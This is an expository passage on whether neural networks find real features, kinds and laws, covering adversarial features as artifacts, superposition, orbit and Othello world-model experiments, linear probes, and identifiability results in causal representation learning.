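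Predictive features that humans cannot recognize could be artifacts rather than real properties, even if they aren't noise. Buckner argues that the choice between signal and noise leaves out artifacts, which carry information but owe their form partly to the method of processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape and color depend largely on the lens. Someone who took the flare for an object in the scene would be wrong, even if they could use it to predict the sun's position accurately.

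Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 is approximately

(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …].

Near each jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18, although the true signal never exceeds 1. With n waves, the peak lies π/(2n) from the jump, so adding waves moves it closer but barely lowers it. The overshoot can therefore be used to locate the jump accurately, but not to estimate the size of the signal there.

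We also can't dismiss a feature as an artifact just because people don't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor, so plumage that looks drab to us may have strong color contrasts for them, and these may explain why a mating display succeeds. A biologist who ignored the contrasts would miss a real property of the feathers.

Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on its purpose. Buckner mentions the director J. J. Abrams, who put hundreds of lens flares into a *Star Trek* film to make the future look bright. But the viewer's purposes don't change where a flare comes from, and a viewer who mistakes one for a weapon's beam has still misread the scene.

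### Tracing how a feature arises

Buckner recommends finding out which types of fragile feature exist and what produces them. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) had already described two types. In one, many weak features become useful in combination, like the 3,000 brightness values in the deer example. Buckner thinks scientists might want to keep some of these, since people might call them textures if they could see them. The other type mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, so scientists lose nothing by keeping only the robust part.

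The most developed account of where fragile features come from appeals to superposition, which is the packing of many features into a smaller number of dimensions. A layer with 100 units can represent thousands of features if each corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity and the directions overlap slightly. When later layers look for feature j, they get

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

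where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "deer" feature by 0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain five of them at full strength. Their overlaps, which can have either sign, partly cancel and typically change the deer reading by about 0.2. An attacker can push all 100 features by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the reading. This raises it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if a deer were fully present.

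Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether interference between features makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that had to pick the category with the most evidence. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had only 2 dimensions for 6 categories, or 30 for 90, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the inputs varied independently, but 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way.

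The account works less well for realistic networks. An attack that makes an image classifier mistake a truck for a car also changes the scores for other categories, such as horse and ship. The overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer was squeezed to two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions for the ten categories. Strongly penalizing large weights during training could raise the second correlation to 0.79 without any deliberate squeezing. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

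Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions so that they overlap, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more packing generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the packing. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image network, with a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. A strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit many overlaps at once. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly change the amount of packing in a realistic network, so they don't know how much of its vulnerability comes from packing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still treats superposition as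 a proposed explanation.

If they are right, the experiment with mislabeled pictures needs a different interpretation. Altering a cat picture toward "deer" may weakly activate many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the network's deer feature, without adding anything that photographs of deer contain. Gorton and Lewis think the altered pictures can teach a new network about ordinary photographs because these interfering features are useful. For this to work, the new network would presumably have to pack its features in a similar way. The alteration would then be an artifact in Buckner's sense. Like a lens flare, it would carry information about something real, in a form that depends on the equipment.

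### Agreement among learning methods

Buckner also suggests triangulation, which sociologists use when no single method is fully trustworthy. If very different methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artifact of any of them. (How far different networks agree on whole concepts is a larger question.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one set of pictures from the features of an ordinary classifier and another from those of a robust one, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained networks on each set by four methods. One method used labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier could identify the categories from each network's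 representations.

Li and colleagues compared each result with the same method's result on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust features kept at least 79% of their usual accuracy with every method, while those trained on the fragile features kept only 31% with the worst method. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

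This is good evidence against treating every feature that predicts labels as a discovery about deer and ships, but it doesn't prove that the features are artifacts. A method that learns to match altered copies of a picture may learn to ignore the fine detail that the alterations disturb. It could then miss a real pattern for much the same reason that people miss the colors of a bird. Buckner anticipates this problem when he warns that triangulation works only if we know which differences between methods matter.

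### Changing the feature and seeing what follows

Buckner's remaining test is intervention, or whether we can use a pattern to change the thing it predicts. He once had visual migraines whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day, probably because of the flickering light. During that period the jagged pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but removing the pattern with medication would not have changed the forest. If biologists could use a network's patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, however, they would have strong evidence that the patterns are not mere artifacts. Buckner allows that this test may be too strict for some sciences, where a pattern that holds across many situations might be enough.

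An adversarial attack on a photograph doesn't show that the feature it alters is an artifact, because it changes the picture and not the animal. Painting antlers onto a picture of a horse does the same, and antlers are a real feature of deer. A better experiment would photograph the same deer and horses with several cameras and lenses. A pattern that stayed with the animals across cameras would probably reflect something about them, such as the texture of their coats, rather than the equipment.

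Even a pattern that consistently appeared with the animals might be only a correlate of the category. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after someone adds a faint gibbon-like texture. So a feature can be real without tracking a kind, and adversarial examples are much clearer evidence about whether a feature tracks a kind than about whether it is real.

### Concepts that people don't have

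*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use their shapes, which define the categories, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, which usually indicate a shoe. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in one dataset. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of one dataset. Adversarial attacks also succeed, and they would fail if the network had learned all and only human concepts.

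On this view, the texture may be a good sign of a sweater, but the network gives it too much weight. Freiesleben argues that an animal's shape should overrule its texture when the two conflict, and that networks often fail to learn this order of importance. They also fail to learn causal roles. In one attack on a model that assessed loan applications, buying a bird made an applicant eligible. Pet owners may repay their loans more often, but acquiring a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

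The boundary between human and non-human features isn't sharp. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labeled. People guessed the networks' labels well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks capture what a thing looks like but can't distinguish looking like something from being it.

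In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) is more reluctant to credit networks with concepts. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that functions as a concept would in some tasks but not in certain others. A network might sort dogs from cats as well as a person does, yet be unable to use the connection between dogs and legs when a new problem requires it. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it with others they acquire later. Boge doubts that training a network to minimize one fixed measure of error gives its representations this flexibility, and cites adversarial examples as a sign that they lack it.

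A proxy can still outperform any concept that people have. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and engineers use the name for networks that succeed by a trick. Boge worries about the opposite case, an "actually smart Hans", in which a network succeeds through features that generalize well but that no scientist has a concept for. AlphaFold2 may be an example. Its predictions matched measured protein structures to within experimental accuracy in about two-thirds of cases in a 2020 competition, but scientists found it very difficult to work out which concepts, if any, it had learned.

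It is more plausible that networks have found a better-informed classification for proteins than for photographs of animals. Human vision is very good at recognizing animals, and the work on superposition and on different learning methods suggests that many of the extra features networks use are by-products. People did not evolve a comparable ability to see how a protein will fold, so their failure to recognize a feature is hardly evidence against its being real. But this inability also makes a proxy harder to detect. We can tell that a network has only a proxy for "dog" because we have the concept and can see cases where the proxy doesn't match it. If a network has a proxy for something nobody has a concept of, biologists can find its limits only by experiment, for example by altering a protein and checking whether it folds as the network predicts.

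## Does accurate prediction show that a network has found the underlying law?

When a network predicts protein shapes using concepts that nobody has, biologists have no right answer to compare those concepts with. Planetary orbits are easier to study because physicists already know the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains tides and falling apples. A network that predicts orbits well might have found something like Kepler's regularity, something like Newton's law, or neither.

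### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometers wide and gave every bin its own token, the unit that a language model processes. The network had 109 million weights and learned from 20 billion tokens to predict each planet's next position.

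On solar systems it had not trained on, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

To see whether the network had learned anything about gravity, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

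F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and summarized its predictions for others using symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance at all.

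Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the five conflicting formulas may only mean that the network's force predictions followed no simple rule. But the task was possible, because the same search recovered Newton's law all five times from predictions the researchers made by looking up the two most similar cases in the training data.

That simpler method had the advantage of working from the true masses, positions and velocities, while the network received only positions. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so no network could infer the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a single known force determines all the others. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses,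 where both bodies visibly move. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which decreases with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A world model is an internal description of the states and rules that generate a network's data. If a network has learned one, its inductive bias should favor rules that fit that model.

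One of their examples is a lattice, in which a counter starts at the left end of a row of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. The network sees only the list of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter at position 2, so the two lists lead to the same state. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves with those labels, and record the labels it gives other lists. They do this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

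The network can't know the label of a position it has seen no examples of, so the researchers don't score its answers as right or wrong. They measure how its answers go together:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that gave the same answer for every list would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second, while one that answered at random would do the reverse. The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they compare the network with an oracle that uses the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

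They also tested networks on the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs caught between it and another of the player's discs. The networks were trained on lists of moves, without board positions. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. "Untrained" networks had random weights before the fine-tuning.

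| | Lattice: respecting state | Lattice: distinguishing state | Othello: respecting state | Othello: distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But training on moves improved neither of its Othello scores.

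However, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board. The transformer already trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. It must have learned something useful about the board that the probe seems to miss, since the probe showed no gain. Still, designs with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks.

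When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. In the probe, networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the lattice, where positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71.

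Training on the next move rewards a network for separating states with different legal moves, which would explain this grouping. But a network that grouped states only this way would soon make mistakes. Two steps left take the counter to the end of the row from position 3 but not from position 4, so a third step left is illegal only in the first case. To predict legal moves every time, the network must encode the difference between the two positions somewhere. It gives that difference too little weight when it learns a new label, much as the Waterbirds networks could recognize birds but relied too much on the background.

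### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined why the orbit network had failed and found that fairly simple changes made a large difference.

Liu and colleagues began with the bins, each of which the network represents by a list of numbers that is random before training. Two neighboring bins therefore start out as unrelated as two distant ones. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces, though the network might encode the map in a less direct form, since it predicted positions accurately. They found that using fewer bins helped, but they mostly avoided the problem by supplying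 the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. This is probably because small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted more accurately than the best networks with bins.

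The most interesting change was to the context, which is the number of earlier positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two. If **r**ₜ is a planet's position at step t, M is the mass of the star and Δt is the time between steps, then approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − GM(Δt)² **r**ₜ/|**r**ₜ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the pull of the star. In these simulations GM was 1 and Δt was 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). In a straight line it would go next to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity takes 0.04 off the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

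Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and tried to read various quantities from their internal activity:

| Context | R² for force | R² for the parameters of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

They conclude that the network with the short context computes forces, as Newton did, while the one with the long context fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler did. The difference is one of degree, since each network also encodes fairly well the quantities that the other uses.

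The last column matters most for whether accurate prediction is evidence of a law. An ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so it gives better long-range predictions. An engineer who chose the more accurate network would choose the one that had learned the regularity. Training also favors accuracy, and a network that could use all 100 positions learned the ellipse without anyone choosing it. The regularity is the better predictor here, and more data of the same type would not change that, whereas in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature the networks used was less accurate than the features they ignored.

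The ellipse is also more than an accidental correlate, because it follows from the law of gravitation whenever a small body orbits a single large one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Kepler with a real gain in understanding, because he could derive the planets' positions in the sky from a compact geometric model. Another network seems to have found a similar regularity. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels encoded frequencies that scaled as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the exponent of −1.5 in Kepler's third law.

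The two approaches give different predictions when something disturbs the orbit, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new path. A network that calculates forces should be accurate again once it has two positions from after the collision, while a network that fits ellipses would for some time be fitting a single ellipse to positions from two different orbits. Liu adds in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the geometric method fails for chaotic motion, and suggests that training on more varied tasks would favor Newton's approach.

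Even the network with the short context learned only part of Newton's law. GM was the same for every orbit, so nothing in the data showed how force depends on mass. If the star's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough, because the network would have needed a third to measure how sharply the path was bending. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which context to choose, and if they had tried several and kept the most accurate network, they would have ended up with one that fits an ellipse.

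### What a linear probe shows

Liu and colleagues read forces and ellipses from their networks using linear probes. A linear probe estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity by the formula

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the outputs of the units in one layer. Researchers choose the w's and b to fit examples for which they know the true value. If the estimates are also accurate for other examples, the layer contains information about the quantity in an easily readable form.

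The best-known use of probes involves Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and other researchers trained on Othello moves in 2023. They found that probes could recover the board from its activity. Those probes were not linear, which left room for doubt because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a sufficiently complex probe might be computing the board itself. Later research found that linear probes work too, provided they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, rather than as black or white.

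Some squares are easy to guess, which could inflate a probe's accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that records where every disc was placed but never flips any. The probe reached 0.99 accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the network keeps track of flips.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this information may be left over from earlier processing. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see how its output changes. In Othello-GPT, they changed the activity so that the probe decoded a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board.

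This does not contradict Vafa and colleagues. A network can use the board to choose its next move and still rely on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers who study networks' internal activity now largely use the term for a representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. Vafa and colleagues also require that the world model guide how the network learns new things.

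High probe accuracy doesn't show that training produced the representation either. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) recommends comparing a trained network with one with random weights, and with a probe that reads the raw input. This matters for the orbits because, with GM fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. A probe might therefore find force in a network that doesn't use it. But the network with the long context also receives the current position, and its R² for force was only about 0.9, so having the position in the input can't be the whole explanation.

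A more basic problem is that researchers have to specify a concept by giving examples, and several concepts can fit the same examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this with Quine's arguments about the indeterminacy of reference. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. The orbit experiment has the same ambiguity. Because no masses varied, the force on a planet was always proportional to its acceleration, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other. The result therefore can't show that the network represents force rather than acceleration.

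Räz also applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection to inferring the best explanation, which is that the best of a limited set of hypotheses may still be false. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses, but a network could be using a third quantity closely related to both. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. The inductive bias probe has a similar limit, since researchers must propose a world model before testing for it. As a partial remedy, Räz suggests comparing the results of different methods and testing them on artificial data in which the intermediate concepts are known. For orbits, researchers could vary the masses, and could also edit the network's internal representation of force to see whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

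Finally, a probe may show that a network encodes the current state correctly without showing that it has the right rule for what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, require both. If zₜ is the network's encoding of the state at time t and aₜ is the action taken, then its internal rule f should satisfy

f(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.

In other words, predicting the next encoding should give the same result as waiting and encoding what actually happens. They illustrated the difference with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. When they added noise to the rule but not to the encoding, probes for the state still had an R² of 1, but task performance got worse.

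They also found that good performance doesn't guarantee an accurate rule. Two recent systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, solved simple control tasks even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. TD-MPC2 has separate components that choose actions and estimate future rewards. When they removed these components and made it plan using only its internal rule, the versions that worked from images did much worse on two of three tasks. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, task success was essentially uncorrelated with the accuracy of the internal predictions (correlation of −0.11).

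### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks were small by current standards, and many trained on a single task. They refute the general claim that accurate prediction requires the underlying law, since one counterexample is enough, but they provide much weaker evidence about how often large models find laws. Language models train on far more varied data, which by Liu's argument should favor general principles, and their training text includes Newton's law. But they also have very long contexts, which favored the ellipse in the orbit experiment.

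Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions along an orbit, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other values. The prompt did not mention that the values were forces. Most of the estimates were poor, although these models can state the law of gravitation when asked. The test is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because it used only five orbits per model and each answer required hundreds of numbers. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the research is about whether models have moved from prediction to world models so far, not whether they ever could.

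Other evidence about large models is mixed. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a finding that the language model Llama-2 linearly encodes the locations of places and the dates of events, though the usual limits of probes apply. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) found that large models that make predictions from tables of data filled in gaps in physical data well, but showed no sign of using the rule that the units in a physical law must match.

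*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also let language models carry out experiments, in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. A model could release particles, watch how they moved, and revise its hypothesis. It then had to submit both a program that predicted new paths and a written explanation of the law. The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so here too, better prediction did not always mean better understanding.

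In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by not telling the models there was anything to discover. They placed 12 models in a simulated room where, for example, two balls might rise whenever they came close together. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and in 28.6% when the researchers asked it to look for a law and gave it a clue. No other model did both in any run, although Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law without adequate experimental support in 16.7% of its runs.

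These experiments test how well a model reasons about new observations, not what training on prediction has built into its weights. A language model could discover an unfamiliar force law by experiment and still do something closer to fitting an ellipse when it continues a list of coordinates. In the successful runs, GPT-6 Astra also had the advantage of choosing its own interventions, which the orbit network could not do. In one scene, after two collisions between a red ball and a blue one, the balls might have been swapping colors, or each might have been changing color independently. The model collided two red balls, which stayed red, and so ruled out independent changes.

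## Under what conditions can a network recover causal variables?

Some of the orbit experiments kept the star's mass fixed, so their data could not show how force depends on mass. What a network can discover depends partly on its data, and researchers in causal representation learning try to work out which data are enough. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that most research on causation starts from variables that somebody has already chosen, such as exercise and heart failure. A camera records only pixels, and an animal's position affects thousands of them. A learner that starts from pixels has to find the causal variables as well as the relations between them.

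### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes and some independent random noise:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ).

The sign := means that the right side determines the left and not the reverse. Here is a model of the barometer, with each quantity measured as a departure from its average:

pressure := U₁
needle := pressure + U₂
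wind := −2 × pressure + U₃

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Pushing the needle down replaces the second line with "needle := −3" and doesn't change the wind. Replacing the first line with "pressure := −3" lowers the needle and raises the wind. A purely statistical model describes how often each combination of values occurs under fixed conditions, while a structural causal model also gives the frequencies under every possible intervention. If Khalidi is right that a kind's core properties cause the others, a structural causal model of gold would have atomic number near the top.

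Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the equations of a correct causal model are independent of one another, so changing one leaves the rest intact. They give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the probabilities can be split up in two ways:

P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude) or P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature).

The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs. But air cools with height in the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) is nearly the same. In the second version, P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) both change. For example, a station that averages 5 °C is more likely to be on a mountain in the country with more mountain stations. Schölkopf and colleagues generalize this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a small change in conditions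 usually affects only a few of the true causal equations. If that is right, a learner can look for variables that make each change appear to affect only a few equations. But the hypothesis is a claim about the world, so mathematics alone can't prove it.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose a studio photographs animals, and each picture depends on two latent variables (unobserved quantities that help to generate the data). Let z₁ be the size of the animal and z₂ the brightness of the lamp. They vary independently, and each has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is proportional to

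exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0). Rotating the axes therefore leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees (combined with a reflection) gives two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The mixtures w₁ and w₂ are also independent and have the same bell curves. If a function f turns z₁ and z₂ into a photograph, another function can turn w₁ and w₂ into the same photograph by converting them back to z₁ and z₂ and then applying f. From the photographs alone, however many there are, a learner can't determine whether the studio varies size and brightness or the two mixtures.

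The mixtures are related to size and brightness much as "grue" and "bleen" are to "green" and "blue". Each pair can be defined in terms of the other, and here the formulas are the same in both directions. But "green" and "grue" eventually give different predictions about emeralds, whereas the two descriptions of the studio always give the same predictions about its photographs. They differ only on interventions, since turning up the lamp changes z₂ alone but changes both w₁ and w₂.

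This problem isn't limited to Gaussian variables. A learner can recover independent non-Gaussian variables from data that mix them linearly, but in 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this is impossible in general when the mixing can be nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about representations that give each latent variable its own component. For any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution and can generate the same data, and in each of them every new variable depends on every old one. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each variable until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the variables together, and then undo the stretching.

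Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods designed to separate latent variables without labels. The seven datasets consisted of simple images, such as colored shapes and toy cars, whose true variables were known. How well a network separated the variables depended more on its random starting weights and the method's settings than on which method was used. Some networks separated them well, but the researchers found no way to identify those networks without consulting the true variables.

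The theorem allows networks to find the true variables, but only when something besides the observations favors the right answer, such as an inductive bias that happens to suit the data.

Causal relations between the latent variables make them harder to recover. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that a learner could always replace the causal variables with the independent noise terms behind them. For example, instead of describing each weather station by its altitude and temperature, we could use its altitude and how much warmer it is than usual for that altitude, without losing information. These two quantities are independent, so the new description no longer includes the causal arrow from altitude to temperature. Even a learner that is given the right variables may be unable to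 find the direction of the arrows. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are independent once we know B, but this is equally true if C causes B and B causes A.

### What makes causal variables recoverable

A learner needs the latent variables to be identifiable, which means that the available data determine them up to some harmless ambiguities. Researchers have found several ways to restore identifiability.

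One is to record an auxiliary variable with each observation, such as the season in which the studio took each photograph. Suppose the animals' size, z₁, has a variance of 4 in winter and 1 in summer. Size and brightness are still independent within each season, but the mixtures w₁ and w₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in winter, so they are dependent. A learner that assumes the true variables are independent within each season can therefore reject these mixtures.

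Data from several environments can help in the same way if the environments differ only in restricted ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the same function produces the observations in every environment and that the environments differ only through interventions on some of the causal equations.

The strongest results assume interventions on single latent variables. A theorem by Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, is a good example. It makes four assumptions:

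- A smooth function f turns the latent variables into observations, and no two settings of the latent variables give the same observation. Otherwise f can be anything, including a deep neural network.
- The latent variables follow a structural causal model with linear equations and Gaussian noise.
- Each intervention affects one latent variable and is perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from all its usual causes.
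- Every latent variable is the target of at least one intervention.

The learner receives one dataset labelled as having no interventions and one for each intervention, without labels for which variable was targeted. According to the theorem, any model of this type that fits all the datasets must have the right number of latent variables, the right values for them and the right causal arrows. Only the variables' listing order and scale remain ambiguous, so the learner might recover a temperature in Fahrenheit or with its sign reversed. Neither ambiguity mixes one variable with another.

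The proof compares how common each observation is before and after an intervention. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4 and affects nothing else. If p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the densities of photograph x before and after, then

ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = (3/8)z₁² − ln 2.

The function f distorts both densities by the same factor, so the distortion cancels when the learner compares them. The learner can then work out how far z₁ is from its average in any photograph from how much more common that photograph has become. In general, each comparison gives a quadratic function of the latent variables, and Buchholz and colleagues use these functions to determine the variables.

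Weaker assumptions require more interventions or leave more ambiguity:

| Result | Latent variables | Interventions needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect intervention on each | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | One imperfect intervention on each, which must change more than the noise | Everything except which variables are causes, direct or indirect, of which |
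| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two, with any smooth equations | One perfect intervention on each | Order, and any smooth stretching of each scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any number, with any smooth equations | Two different perfect interventions on each | Order, and any smooth stretching of each scale |

The results in the last two rows also require the learner to know the number of latent variables, and the result in the third row assumes that certain unlikely coincidences between the datasets do not occur. For the last row, the learner must also know which two datasets share a target. This is a lot of information, because *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions share targets is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to the order of the variables.

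Recovering only the causal arrows between hidden variables requires less than recovering the variables themselves. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, give conditions under which a learner can recover the arrows with at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, even without knowing how many hidden variables there are. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions that affect several variables at once, but requires linear mixing and a form of sparsity.

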